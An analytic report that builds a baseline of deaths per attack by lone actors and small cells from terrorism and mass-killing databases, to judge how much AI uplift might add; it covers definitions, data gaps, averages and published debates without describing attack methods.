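# How deadly lone attackers and small groups have been, and what AI could change

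## What a lethality baseline is and why AI assessments need one

A lethality baseline estimates how often individuals and small groups attack people, and how many they kill, without help from artificial intelligence (AI). Analysts need one because AI developers and governments now test whether chatbots and similar systems could help someone commit mass murder. These tests can show that a model produces dangerous information on request, but not how many more people would die as a result. That depends largely on what the user could have done without AI.

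### Terms

In this report, a lone actor is a person who plans and carries out an attack without direction or practical help from others. *Lone-Actor terrorism in Europe*, a 2025 publication from the Barcelona research centre CIDOB, notes that scholars have not agreed on a definition. One that leading researchers favour is an individual who commits an act of terrorism alone, without belonging to a group or taking formal direction from one. The definition used here also includes attackers without a political cause, because they can kill as many people as those with one, but it excludes anyone who had practical help.

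A small cell is two to nine people who act together outside the control of a larger organisation. The size limit comes from START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, which calls such groups autonomous cells. START's database, described in *Foundational Datasets* (Binder 2025), covers 593 events between 1990 and 2024 in which non-state actors used, sought or plotted to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) materials. Formal groups account for 64.4 percent of the events, lone individuals for 14.2 percent and small cells for 7.8 percent, with the type of attacker unknown in the rest. An average over the whole database would therefore mostly describe organisations, some of them insurgent armies with money and territory, and would be a poor guide to what individuals have done.

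Lethality means deaths per attack, leaving out the attacker. If four victims and the attacker die, the lethality is four.

Uplift is the change AI makes to what an attacker can do, compared with the same attacker using other available sources. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define it in nearly the same way, as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm "beyond what conventional tools already enable". Both definitions depend on what the same attacker could have done without AI. Nobody can observe that directly for an attacker who used AI, so analysts have to estimate it, either from experiments that give AI to only some participants or from the record of people who attacked before AI could help them.

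### Why a dangerous answer says little about deaths

Suppose that in one year 100 people who want to kill strangers ask a chatbot the same question, and all of them get a dangerous answer. An evaluation that counts dangerous answers would give the model the worst possible score. Suppose also that one in ten of these people goes on to attack, and that each attack kills two people. The others lose their nerve, make mistakes or are stopped by the police. There would be ten attacks and 20 deaths that year.

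How many of those 20 deaths the chatbot added depends on how many of the 100 people would have found the same information without it. If 90 would have found it in a library or through a search engine, and one in ten of them would have attacked, there would have been nine attacks and 18 deaths anyway, so the chatbot added two deaths. If only ten would have found it, there would have been one attack and two deaths, so the chatbot added 18. The transcripts are identical in both cases, so reading them can't settle which is true. The chatbot may also have added no deaths, if the people who couldn't find the information alone lacked the skill or resolve to use it. All ten attacks would then have come from people who could have found the information without the chatbot.

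An average of two deaths per attack can mislead if it leaves out rare, very deadly attacks. Suppose each attack, with or without AI, has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing 10,000 people. If the chatbot causes one extra attack, as in the first case, it now adds about 12 expected deaths instead of two. At ten attacks a year, a catastrophe of that size would happen about once a century, so a thirty-year record would probably contain none. An analyst who estimated the risk only from the deaths in such a record would miss about five-sixths of the expected deaths.

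The arithmetic multiplies how often people attempt an attack, what share of attempts succeed, and how many people a successful attack kills. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) uses the same quantities for catastrophic terrorism. A dangerous answer from an AI model might change any of them or none.

Much safety testing still stops once a model produces harmful content. Vaccaro and colleagues observe this in red-teaming, where testers deliberately try to draw out such content. The published reports rarely measure what motivated people could do with ordinary tools such as a web search. Vaccaro and colleagues propose dividing the performance of people with AI by the performance of people without it. If performance is measured in deaths, the ratio in the example is about 1.1 when 90 people could have found the information elsewhere, and 10 when only ten could.

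The ratio lets us compare tasks with different units, but it doesn't show the size of the baseline it multiplies. A ratio of 10 adds 18 deaths to a baseline of two, while a ratio of 1.1 adds 100 to a baseline of 1,000. If a person could achieve nothing unaided, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite, however little harm that person could do with help. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign that someone incapable has become capable. That seems a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't tell us how many deaths could result.

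Company policies can leave a similar gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews the documents in which AI developers set the level of danger that would trigger extra precautions. One framework it examines sets its CBRN threshold at "material uplift" beyond public research and tools but does not define how much uplift is material.

The uplift from AI also depends on who is using it. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but their lack of expertise and the physical work still hold them back. Organised groups can pool their skills to act on the same information. States may gain least in relative terms because they start from a high level, though a modest improvement in their capability could matter more in absolute terms. Trials with trained biologists therefore measure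 something different from trials with novices, and an analyst studying lone attackers needs a baseline drawn from lone attackers.

The phrase "other available sources" could include rival chatbots and models that anyone can download. If it does, each new model adds little to the last, even if AI as a whole has changed a great deal. The baseline here therefore excludes AI. Most of the historical record suits this purpose because it predates capable chatbots, although an attacker in 1995 also lacked much of what an ordinary search engine offers now.

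### Two rival intuitions

Long before chatbots, people who worried about violence by individuals disagreed about how much to worry.

Some scholars argue that technology steadily increases how much one person can destroy. The cosmologist Martin Rees first wrote about the hazards of biotechnology in 2002. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), an article written with the psychologist Steven Pinker, he describes the worst case as "a deranged loner with biotech expertise" who does not care how many people die. The legal scholars Wittes and Blum argue in *The Future of Violence* (2015) that states are no longer the only ones able to inflict mass suffering. They call the result a world of "many-to-many threats", in which anyone can attack anyone from anywhere. The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the idea in its most general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). His hypothesis is that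 continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world gains far stronger preventive policing or global governance. He regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

On the other view, terrorists mostly use cheap, familiar means and kill few people, and new technology changes this less than commentators expect. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes terrorist groups as mostly conservative in their methods. A failed experiment wastes scarce money, exposes the network and embarrasses the group, so groups keep using what they know works. The brief predicts that AI will make less skilled attackers modestly more competent, without a dramatic increase in sophisticated attacks.

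Pinker reaches a similar conclusion by multiplying the small number of people who want senseless destruction by the fraction with the knowledge, skill, intelligence and discipline to bring it about. He adds that complex plots tend to fail because of mishaps, incompetence, defection and surveillance. Rees replies that one success is too many if the damage spreads around the globe.

In 2017, Pinker accepted Rees's bet, for $400, that one instance of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting before 2021. Uncertainty about the origin of Covid-19 delayed a settlement for years. In *Betting men*, a letter to *The Spectator*, Pinker (2024) reports that they adopted a forecasting site's criterion, under which he won, but concedes that this does not resolve the scientific question.

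The bet is very weak evidence about lone attackers. It covered accidents as well as attacks. And if the annual chance of such a catastrophe were 1 percent, the probability of four years without one would still be 96 percent. If the annual chance were 0.1 percent, that probability would be 99.6 percent. Pinker's win hardly helps distinguish between these two risks, although one is ten times the other.

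The disagreement is also narrower than it looks. Pinker accepts that wars and pandemics have a "thick tail", meaning that catastrophic events are unlikely but not astronomically so. Rees does not claim that a typical plot succeeds. They disagree about how far past obstacles will remain effective.

A thought experiment of Bostrom's shows how much those obstacles matter. In any large population, a small number of people would use a nuclear weapon even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual". If nuclear weapons had been easy to make, these people might have destroyed hundreds of cities. If one small bomb instead took a cell of five semi-skilled people a full year to make, Bostrom thinks most cities would plausibly survive. People's motives are the same in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from how hard the weapon is to make.

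The conservative view also has a weakness, because part of CSIS's argument is about organisations and applies less well to individuals. A lone actor has no network to expose and no supporters to alienate, so fear of a failed experiment may deter them less. The brief's other point applies better to lone actors. Untrained people often fail during an attack because of stress, inexperience or poor logistics, and AI cannot eliminate those problems.

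Some analysts take a position between the camps. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, a 2026 study of the Islamic State, Broekaert and Clarke criticise the assumption that each new technology will transform terrorism. They conclude that AI makes the worst cases more severe but the likelier ones only moderately so, and that small gains can still add up over time. They also summarise Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory of "lethal empowerment", which holds that violent extremists typically adopt technologies that are cheap, portable, easy to conceal, simple to use and openly sold. A chatbot fits much of that description, so a preference for cheap and simple tools is no reason to expect attackers to ignore AI. But they may well use it without killing more people than before.

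### Three questions for the record

To weigh these views, we need a record that lets us answer three questions. The first is how many people a typical attack by a lone actor or small cell kills, counting the attacks that kill nobody. If someone claims that AI will turn incapable people into ordinary attackers, we can use this number to estimate how many people each additional attacker would kill.

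The second is the highest death toll to expect from a single attack over a given period. The worst attack so far is a poor guide to this, since a short record can easily lack the deadliest kind of attack. Attacks with very high death tolls form the tail of the distribution. Researchers often describe this tail with a power law, in which the frequency of attacks falls as a fixed power of their death toll, so extreme attacks are rare but not negligible.

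The third is what limited past attackers. A bottleneck is the missing skill, material, planning, access or resolve that stops an attack or keeps it small. AI can add deaths only by easing a bottleneck or by leading more people to try. Binder suggests that abandoned and failed CBRN plots may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do. But these plots are harder to study, because START works only from public sources and details of a case often emerge late.

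The analyst first chooses which attacks and deaths to count, then measures the typical death toll, estimates the tail of rare, very deadly attacks, and tests whether attacks have become deadlier. The analyst then looks for what held attackers back and which part of the baseline AI could change. These steps must come before comparing known AI-assisted plots with the baseline and judging how useful uplift trials and legal thresholds are.

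What follows gives published counts, outcomes and general causes. It leaves out how attackers carried out their attacks, what they used, what would have made failed attempts work, and how anyone got past a chatbot's refusals.

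## Choosing which attacks and deaths to count

No existing database covers exactly the attacks needed for a baseline for lone actors and small cells. Researchers built the main databases to study terrorism, extremism or gun violence, and each has its own rule for which attacks to include. An analyst who averages the deaths in one of them accepts its rule, perhaps without noticing. It is safer to decide what to count first, then check what each database leaves out.

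### Political attacks or any mass killing

START's Global Terrorism Database (GTD), the best-known public record of political attacks, holds more than 200,000 attacks from 1970 onwards. According to START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021), an incident must be intentional, involve violence or an immediate threat of it, and be carried out by someone other than a state. It must also meet two of three criteria: it has a political, economic, religious or social goal; it is intended to coerce, intimidate or send a message to people beyond the immediate victims; and it falls outside legitimate warfare. An attack with no clear political goal can therefore qualify. START flags doubtful cases so that users can remove them, but it has done so systematically only for attacks after 1997.

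The US Extremist Crime Database (ECDB) selects cases by the offender's beliefs. Freilich and Chermak (2012) built it to cover violent and financial crimes in the United States by the far right, the far left and supporters of movements such as al-Qaeda. It includes routine crimes by extremists as well as ideological ones, so a count of every killing in it will include some that had nothing to do with politics. It also covers killings much more fully than lesser violence. START's *Creation of a Database of U.S. Extremist Crime, 1990-2005* reports that researchers found more than 4,000 crimes by far-right extremists but coded only the most serious, mainly homicides and attempted homicides.

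A newer dataset covers only lone actors. In *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, an article on the US homeland security news site HSToday, Mahmut Cengiz and Kutluer Karademir describe 923 attacks in 64 countries between 2010 and 2024. They include only attackers who had an identifiable terrorist ideology, took no orders from a terrorist organisation and had no formal ties to one.

A baseline for uplift has to cover attackers with a private grievance as well as those with a political motive, because both face the same practical obstacles and could ask a chatbot for the same help. Including private grievances makes the count less comparable with most research on terrorism, which covers only political attacks.

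Requiring a political motive also excludes attacks whose motive is unknown. After the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, investigators searched the attacker's home, vehicle and electronics, but weeks later they still had no conclusive motive (McBride and Hagy, 2024, *The Challenge of Detecting Ideologically Unattached Terrorists*). Cengiz and Karademir require evidence of motive, such as statements, writings or social media posts, so their data exclude attackers who leave none. This may exclude severe attacks more often, because attackers in their data were more likely to die in them and so could not be questioned. An analyst can see how much this matters by counting with and without the unexplained attacks.

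A count of every mass killing would include many killings in homes and within families, from which we can learn little about what someone can do to strangers in a public place. The Associated Press, *USA Today* and Northeastern University maintain a database of US incidents since 2006 in which four or more people, not counting the killer, died within 24 hours, whatever the weapon. ASIS International's *2025 U.S. Mass Killings Decrease, But Don't Expect a Permanent Downward Trend* (2025) reports that 67 percent of these incidents happened in or around homes and 48 percent involved family members.

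Databases of public mass shootings exclude most domestic cases. *Data User Guide and Methodology Documentation* (Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi, 2026) describes one that covers the United States from 1999 to 2024 and treats these shootings as targeted acts of violence. Another, from the Violence Prevention Project Research Center, starts in 1966 and counts only shootings with at least four deaths. Neither includes public attacks without firearms, so an analyst would have to add those from the AP database.

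A threshold of four deaths also excludes attacks that injure many people but kill few. The AP database leaves out the August 2025 shooting at Annunciation Church in Minneapolis because only two people died, although more than 20 others were injured. Databases with this threshold are useful for counting very deadly attacks, but not for estimating the harm a typical attack does.

### Alone, or with encouragement from others

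Kenyon, Baker-Beall and Binder, in *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, reviewed 109 empirical sources and found that definitions differ over how much help a lone actor can have. Some researchers require the attacker to act entirely alone, while others allow one or two helpers. Some exclude anyone with outside support. Others include even attackers who answer to a formal chain of command, as long as one person carries out the attack.

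Ramón Spaaij and Mark Hamm object to counting pairs and trios as lone actors because this inflates the number and hides differences that matter for prevention. Spaaij, a sociologist whose work the review summarises, found that lone actors carried out only 1.8 percent of terrorist attacks in 15 countries between 1968 and 2010.

Other researchers doubt that a yes-or-no test can work. Borum, Fein and Vossekuil propose three scales: how alone the attacker was, how much direction they received, and how clear the motive was.

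For an analyst of uplift, the most useful distinction is between encouragement and practical help. People who have only read propaganda or talked to sympathisers online still have to do everything themselves. An organisation that supplies money, training or planning changes what they can do, and an AI system might replace some of that help. The boundary is sometimes blurred because jihadist platforms offer technical guidance along with encouragement, as Cengiz and Karademir note. One workable rule is to treat material that anyone could read as part of the attacker's surroundings, and advice tailored to the attacker as help.

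The GTD makes this distinction only roughly. It has a field for unaffiliated individuals, but that field can cover several people acting together. The analyst also has to check how many attackers took part and whether anyone helped them beforehand.

### Failed attacks and foiled plots

The GTD includes failed attacks but not plots that nobody tried to carry out. To count an attack, START requires the attackers to be "out the door", on their way to carry it out. Planning and acquiring supplies are not enough.

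START's newer database, Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V), includes plots stopped earlier in their planning. It covers only the United States, but it includes school, workplace and other public attacks without a political motive. START's *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States Data Codebook* (2026) separates three outcomes. An attack counts as successful if the attacker uses a weapon, even if nobody is hurt, but an assassination counts as successful only if the target dies. A failed attack stops because of the attacker's own actions, such as a mistake or a change of heart. A foiled plot stops because someone else intervenes, and START includes it only if the plotter had identified a possible target and taken at least one step to prepare.

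These categories can change the average number of deaths per attack by a factor of nearly four. HSToday's *Report Tracks Nearly 3,000 Terrorism and Targeted Violence Incidents Across U.S.* gives START's totals for 2023 to 2025: 2,976 incidents, 781 of them with casualties, and 491 victims killed. The average is 0.63 deaths when counting only incidents with casualties, 0.29 when leaving out only the 42.3 percent of incidents in which plotters were foiled, and 0.16 when counting every incident.

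Counting only attacks that killed someone produces an even larger error. In Cengiz and Karademir's data, 28 percent of attacks caused a death, and the average over all attacks was 1.02 deaths. Among the deadly attacks alone, the average works out to about 3.7. If the lowest death toll in a dataset is one or more, the dataset leaves out attackers who tried and killed nobody, so it can't show how often attackers fail.

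Foiled plots need separate treatment because they help to estimate how many people try to attack and how many get as far as attacking, but not how many people a plotter would have killed. A foiled plot may have killed no one because the police did good work rather than because the plotter was incompetent. Detection also depends on how hard the police look, and START draws its evidence of preparation mainly from court records, so plots that people quietly abandoned are missing. START also counts a single foiled plan against several separate targets as several incidents, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* on T2V.

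Lethality is therefore best measured over attacks that people at least attempted, as in the GTD, with foiled plots counted separately. T2V is also limited as a baseline because it begins in January 2023, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, so some of its attackers could have used a capable chatbot. START plans to add earlier years.

### Deaths and injuries

Whether a victim dies often depends on luck and medical care, which is a reason to count the injured as well as the dead. The criminologist James Densley credits a fast emergency response with saving the injured in Minneapolis. Better trauma care can reduce deaths even when attackers are as capable as before.

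Cengiz and Karademir combine deaths and injuries in a severity score, in which about 20 wounded people count as much as one death. Their average attack caused 1.02 deaths and 4.4 injuries, so it would score about 1.24. If ten wounded people counted as much as one death, it would score about 1.46. Neither weight is objectively correct, and a change in a single score doesn't show whether deaths or injuries changed.

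Injury counts are also less reliable than death counts. Until 2017, START left the number of people injured in New York on September 11 blank because a valid estimate was hard to make. It then used an estimate from the victims' compensation fund. A baseline should be based on deaths, with injuries listed alongside.

The death count also has to leave out the attackers. The GTD's main death figure includes them, as Our World in Data's *Terrorism deaths* (2023) explains. In Cengiz and Karademir's data, the attacker died in about 37 percent of the cases with a known outcome. Adding those deaths would raise the average deaths per case from 1.02 to about 1.39.

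The GTD records attackers' deaths separately, so an analyst can usually subtract them from the total. But if nobody knows how many victims died, the total may include only the attackers' deaths. Subtraction then gives zero victims even though the true number is unknown.

### One country or the world

A count from one country with good reporting is more consistent than one covering many countries, since the same press, courts and police document every case, but it may not apply elsewhere. Spaaij found lone-actor terrorism more common in the United States than in other Western countries, and most of the detailed databases cover only the United States.

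Worldwide data include more of the rare, very deadly attacks, but one conflict can dominate the data. About half of the attacks Cengiz and Karademir studied took place in Israel and the Palestinian territories, compared with 21 percent in Europe and 18 percent in North America. Their worldwide average therefore largely reflects one region, so analysts should also calculate the average without it.

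Thin reporting also distorts the count. START adds an attack to the GTD only if at least one high-quality source documents it, and such sources are scarce in some places. Our World in Data's *The Global Terrorism Database* warns that attacks in remote places, unsuccessful attacks and less deadly ones are more likely to be missing. It advises caution about early trends outside Western Europe and North America.

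Because of the missing attacks, the record understates how many attacks happened and overstates how many people they killed on average. Suppose a country has 100 attacks, of which 20 kill two people each and 80 kill nobody. The true average is 0.4 deaths per attack. If the press reports every deadly attack but only half of the others, the database will contain 60 attacks, with an average of 0.67 deaths. So if a country has few recorded attacks but many deaths per attack, the reason may be that it has few reporters.

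Countries with dense reporting are therefore the better source for the typical death toll. The analyst needs data from the whole world to study the deadliest attacks, because one country has too few of them and journalists rarely miss an attack that kills dozens.

### Changes in collection that look like trends

Four organisations have collected data for the GTD. Pinkerton, a private security company, recorded attacks as they happened until 1997. A second team compiled the data for most of the following decade in retrospect, after some news sources had disappeared. A third took over in April 2008, and START's own staff have done the work for attacks since November 2011. START's new software for sorting news articles contributed to a dramatic rise in recorded attacks in 2012. In *Using GTD*, START tells researchers to adjust for breaks in the data at the start of 1998, in April 2008 and at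 the start of 2012.

The year 1993 is missing from the GTD. START's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the GTD explains that Pinkerton's index cards for that year were lost before START received the collection. A chart that counts the missing year as zero would wrongly show no terrorism in 1993.

The database also lacks recent attacks, because START lost its funding for the work after collecting part of the data for 2021. The main file ends in 2020, and a separate file holds the partial 2021 data. In 2025, federal grant terminations removed about 40 percent of START's annual budget, and it might have to charge for data, according to its *Letter from the Director*.

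Extending the GTD with another source could make terrorism appear to double or halve suddenly, because databases can differ widely in how many attacks they record. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) uses TerrorismTracker, a commercial database that begins in 2007. The index counted 2,944 incidents in 2025, according to Human Progress. Cengiz and Karademir cite another database, GTTAC, which recorded roughly 7,000 to 10,000 attacks a year over the previous seven years. If counts change suddenly in many unrelated countries when the collectors change, the cause is more likely to be the data collection than the attackers.

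The most recent years can falsely appear less deadly because information about some killings emerges late. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which tracks extremism in the United States, first counted 17 extremist-related murders in 2023 and later raised the figure to 20. It also raised its count for 2022 from 25 to 28. ADL's *Murder and Extremism in the United States in 2024* explains that links to extremism can take months or years to emerge, and that totals usually settle after about five years.

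### Four attacks under two definitions

Four well-known attacks show how much these choices matter. The narrow definition below counts only political attacks by one person without helpers. The broad definition counts attacks by one to nine people outside the control of a larger organisation, whatever their motive and even if it is unknown.

| Attack | Victims killed | Attackers | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
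|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | 168 | One attacker with an accomplice; political motive | Out | In |
| September 11, 2001 | 2,977 | 19 hijackers under al-Qaeda's direction | Out | Out |
| Norway, 2011 | 77 | One attacker; political motive | In | In |
| Las Vegas, 2017 | 60 | One attacker; no clear motive | Out | In |
| **Largest toll counted** | | | **77** | **168** |

The largest death toll more than doubles under the broad definition, because that definition includes the Oklahoma City bombing. Researchers who allow one or two helpers could even class it as a lone-actor attack. Under the narrow definition, the Norway attack is the deadliest of these four, but not necessarily the deadliest ever. Kenyon and colleagues also class the 2016 attack in Nice, which killed 86 people, as lone-actor terrorism.

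The figure for Norway depends on what counts as one attack. The attacker killed eight people in Oslo and 69 on the island of Utøya. Under START's rules, attacks in separate places are separate incidents, even if the same person commits them on the same day, so the largest toll in a single incident would be 69. For attacks after 1997, the GTD links related incidents, so an analyst can add their tolls together.

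Both definitions exclude September 11, and most baselines for lone actors omit it too. The main reason is that al-Qaeda chose, trained and paid the hijackers and directed the plan, so the death toll can't be used to estimate what a few people achieve on their own. The teams were small enough to count as small cells, since START treats the day as four attacks, each by four or five men.

An analyst who expects AI to replace much of what an organisation provides might still want September 11 as a comparison, which works if it is kept separate from the baseline. START's *Twenty-Five Years of Ideological Homicide Victimization in the United States of America* takes this approach with the ECDB. Excluding September 11, it counts 62 people killed in 38 homicide events by extremists associated with al-Qaeda and its allies between 1990 and 2014, or 1.6 per event. Including the four September 11 attacks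 would raise the average to about 72.

START's brief also leaves out Oklahoma City, an omission that is harder to justify in a baseline that includes small cells. It counts 177 events in which far-right extremists killed 245 people, or 1.4 per event. Adding Oklahoma City would raise that average to 2.3. An analyst can report the average with and without that attack, but has to include it when estimating how often the deadliest attacks occur.

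## Measuring the usual death toll of lone attackers and groups

Most attacks by lone actors kill nobody, and the average is about 0.5 to 1 death per attack. The best-known estimate comes from Ramón Spaaij's 2012 book *Understanding Lone Wolf Terrorism*. *What Does the Recent Spate of Lone Wolf Terrorist Attacks Mean?* (Gartenstein-Ross, 2014) summarises the book's data on 88 lone actors, who carried out 198 attacks in 15 Western countries between 1968 and 2010. These attacks killed an average of 0.62 people each, compared with 1.6 for all terrorist attacks in the same countries. Excluding the lone-actor attacks raises the 1.6 only to about 1.62, because they were a small share of the total.

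### Average deaths per attack

Spaaij's figures imply about 123 deaths in 43 years, or fewer than three a year across the 15 countries. The average attacker struck more than twice and killed about 1.4 people in all. The expected number of deaths from one more attacker therefore depends on how many times that person would attack.

The data stop just before the 2011 attack in Norway, whose 77 deaths would raise the average from 0.62 to about 1.0. Gartenstein-Ross thinks there is a case for leaving it out as an outlier, since the next deadliest lone actor killed 18 people over several attacks. Leaving it out makes sense for describing a usual attack, but not for estimating total deaths, because one man killed more than 60 percent as many people in a day as the other 88 lone actors had killed in four decades.

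Cengiz and Karademir report a higher average in HSToday, 1.02 deaths per attack, which implies about 940 deaths between 2010 and 2024. The attacks in Norway and Nice fall within those years. If the dataset includes both, they account for 163 of the deaths, and the remaining attacks would average about 0.84. The two datasets also cover different places, so the rise from 0.62 doesn't show that lone actors have become more capable.

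Attacks in the United States have had similar results. *Domestic Terrorism Offender-Level Database (DTOLD)* (McBride, Strayer and colleagues, 2025) covers 319 adults who attacked there between 2001 and 2020, some alone and some with others. Its attacks come from the GTD, and it excludes offenders with Islamist motives. Of the 319, 57 percent neither killed nor injured anyone, 23 percent injured people without killing, and 20 percent killed at least one person. Their 303 attacks killed 236 people, an average of 0.78 per attack. The true average is probably lower, because the researchers could not identify who carried out 237 of the 599 attacks in the period, and the police seldom fail to identify someone who has killed many people.

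The most recent figures cover all terrorist attackers in the West. The Institute for Economics & Peace counted 1,449 attacks and 990 deaths between 2007 and 2025, an average of 0.68 deaths per attack. In 2025 alone, 57 people died in 53 attacks, or 1.08 per attack. Just over half of them died in two attacks, one in New Orleans that killed 14 people and one at Bondi Beach in Sydney, where a father and son killed 15.

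The institute also gives an average of about 3.5 deaths per attack in the West for 2017, but its own counts for that year, 146 deaths in 176 attacks, average 0.83. Dividing the published totals is safer than copying the published average.

The institute counted 13 terrorist attacks in the United States in 2025, with 28 deaths, or 2.2 per attack. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism, also covers violence driven by personal grievances. It lists 39 attacks and 50 deaths, or 1.3 per attack.

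A single attack can change any of these averages a great deal:

| Data | Deaths per attack | Change | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaaij's lone actors, 15 countries, 1968–2010 | 0.62 | Add Norway, 2011 | 1.0 |
| US domestic extremists, 2001–2020 | 0.78 | Remove Las Vegas, 2017 | 0.58 |
| All terrorist attackers in the West, 2025 | 1.08 | Remove Bondi Beach, 2025 | 0.81 |

### Mean, median or share of deadly attacks

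The mean is the right measure for estimating total deaths, because multiplying it by the number of attacks gives the expected total. However, a few extreme cases can dominate it. *Politically Motivated Killers* (Nowrasteh, 2026) counts 208 terrorists who killed at least one person on US soil between 1975 and 2025. They murdered 3,577 people, an average of about 17 each. Without the 19 hijackers of September 11 and their victims, the average is about three.

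The median describes the typical attack better. In Cengiz and Karademir's data, 28 percent of attacks killed someone and 53 percent injured someone, so the median was zero deaths and at least one injury. Among the American offenders, even the 75th percentile was zero deaths. But the median is a poor measure of change. If AI raised the share of deadly attacks from 28 to 49 percent, deaths could rise by three-quarters and the median would still be zero.

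The share of attacks that kill anyone would show that change, and one terrible attack hardly affects it. With 923 attacks, the statistical margin of error on the 28 percent is only about three percentage points either way. But an attack that kills one person affects the share as much as one that kills 50, so analysts also need the average death toll of the deadly attacks. Multiplying the two figures gives the mean death toll across all attacks. Keeping them separate helps analysts see whether attackers are succeeding more often or killing more people when they succeed.

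If AI only turned incapable people into ordinary lone attackers, at 0.62 to 1.02 deaths per attack, it would take about 1,000 to 1,600 additional attacks a year to cause 1,000 additional deaths. Cengiz and Karademir put the current number of lone-actor attacks at a few hundred a year worldwide. Anyone forecasting thousands of additional deaths a year therefore has to assume either a huge increase in the number of attackers or attacks far deadlier than usual.

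### Do groups kill more people per attack?

Commentators often suggest that AI could give one person the abilities of a team. If teams kill more people per attack than lone attackers do, that would be a reason to expect AI to make lone attackers deadlier.

Lone actors carried out 93 percent of fatal terrorist attacks in the West over the last five years, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index Briefing 2026* (2026). The previous edition gave the same figure, as reported in WFIN's *Lone wolf attacks surge in the West as terrorism intensifies globally* (2025). This figure is a share of attacks and doesn't measure how many people each one killed. The Bondi Beach attack, which was among the other 7 percent, caused 26 percent of the West's terrorism deaths in 2025. *The Evolving Role of the World's Deadliest Terrorist Groups*, an article on the institute's website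 Vision of Humanity, notes that lone actors' attacks often cause fewer casualties than those of organised groups.

A fair comparison of lone actors and groups has to cover the same countries. By the institute's count, terrorist attacks kill an average of 2.2 people in countries at war or in a smaller armed conflict, and 0.9 elsewhere. A worldwide average for groups would largely reflect insurgencies, so it should not be compared with an average for Western lone actors.

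There are reasons to expect either lone attackers or groups to be deadlier. Lawfare's *Wolves Who Are Lonely* attributes the low casualties of lone attacks partly to one person having to do all the work that an organisation can divide among its members. But each additional member of a group might talk, lose heart or turn informer. Gartenstein-Ross adds that prosecutors can charge a group with conspiracy even if everything its members have done so far would otherwise be legal, whereas one person cannot conspire alone.

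*Deadlier in the U.S.?* (Phillips, 2015) compared attacks in 15 developed countries between 1970 and 2010, using Spaaij's data for lone actors and the GTD for groups. In a summary for the political science site Good Authority (2016), Phillips reports that the average group attack killed almost one person, and the average lone attack about half as many. Spaaij's comparison had put the average for all terrorism at 1.6 deaths per attack. Both comparisons use the same lone attackers, so the size of the gap depends heavily on which group attacks the researcher counts.

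After Phillips adjusted for other differences between the attacks, organisations were still deadlier than lone actors in most countries, but lone actors were deadlier in the United States. McBride and colleagues cite his estimate that an American lone actor's attack causes more than twice as many deaths (124 percent more) as an attack by an unknown group.

Phillips attributes the American exception to strong policing. US agencies monitor phone calls and internet traffic, and the FBI can pursue an organisation across state lines, while Europe has no police force with equivalent powers. These powers should hamper groups, whose members have to communicate, more than people who tell nobody their plans.

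Policing might make American groups less deadly, but surveillance can't explain why American lone actors also kill more people than lone actors in other countries. Phillips leaves this to future research, suggesting copycat attacks, other cultural factors or easier access to weapons as possible causes. The United States is also the only exception among the 15 countries, so it is hard to separate the effect of policing from that of anything else that makes the country unusual.

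### Attackers who meant to kill

Some of the difference between groups and lone actors may come from their aims. Some movements avoid hurting people, and counting their attacks lowers the average for groups. Turner, Chermak and Freilich dealt with this in *Attacks from lone terrorists in the US are more severe* by studying 230 homicide incidents from the ECDB, reasoning that all the attackers had meant to kill.

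For every death a lone actor caused, people who acted with others but outside any clear group caused about 0.4, and members of informal and formal groups caused just over 0.6. Turner and colleagues describe most of these differences as marginal. The gap was clearer when they counted injuries as well as deaths. For every casualty a lone actor caused, people who acted with others caused about 0.2 and group members about 0.3. Lone actors were still deadlier when the researchers left out the September 11 attacks, the Oklahoma City bombing or both.

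Surprisingly, people acting together outside a clear group, the nearest equivalent here to small cells, caused the fewest deaths. But Turner and colleagues adjusted for the number of attackers, along with weapons, ideology, mental health and whether the attack was a suicide mission. If more attackers make an attack deadlier, this adjustment removes some of the effect that matters for the comparison with AI. The sample also includes only homicides, so it cannot show whether people fail more often alone or together.

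### Affiliation instead of a yes-or-no test

The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security judged in 2022 that lone actors were the deadliest domestic extremist threat in the United States. CNA (2025), the research organisation that published McBride and colleagues' database, concluded in a December brief that research supports this assessment.

McBride and colleagues measured how closely each offender in the database was tied to other extremists by giving points for 20 characteristics, such as having accomplices, belonging to an extremist group or receiving training from one. They divided the offenders into four equal groups by score. Offenders in the least affiliated group killed an average of 1.7 people each, and the averages for the other three groups, in order of increasing affiliation, were 0.75, 0.39 and 0.35.

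The Las Vegas attacker accounts for much of the gap between the least affiliated quarter and the others. He killed or injured 927 people, and he must belong to that quarter because no other quarter had even 200 casualties in total. Without him, the quarter's average falls from 1.7 deaths to about 1.0, which is still the highest of the four. The study also relied largely on statistical methods that a single extreme case can't dominate, and these showed a significant difference in deaths between the least affiliated offenders and each of the other groups.

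Intentions again explain part of the difference. Environmental and animal-rights extremists tended to have high affiliation scores, and the 37 offenders who attacked for that cause killed or injured nobody. When McBride and colleagues looked only at the 114 attacks that hurt someone, they found no significant difference in deaths between the four groups. The least affiliated offenders still caused more casualties than the two most affiliated groups, much as Turner and colleagues found.

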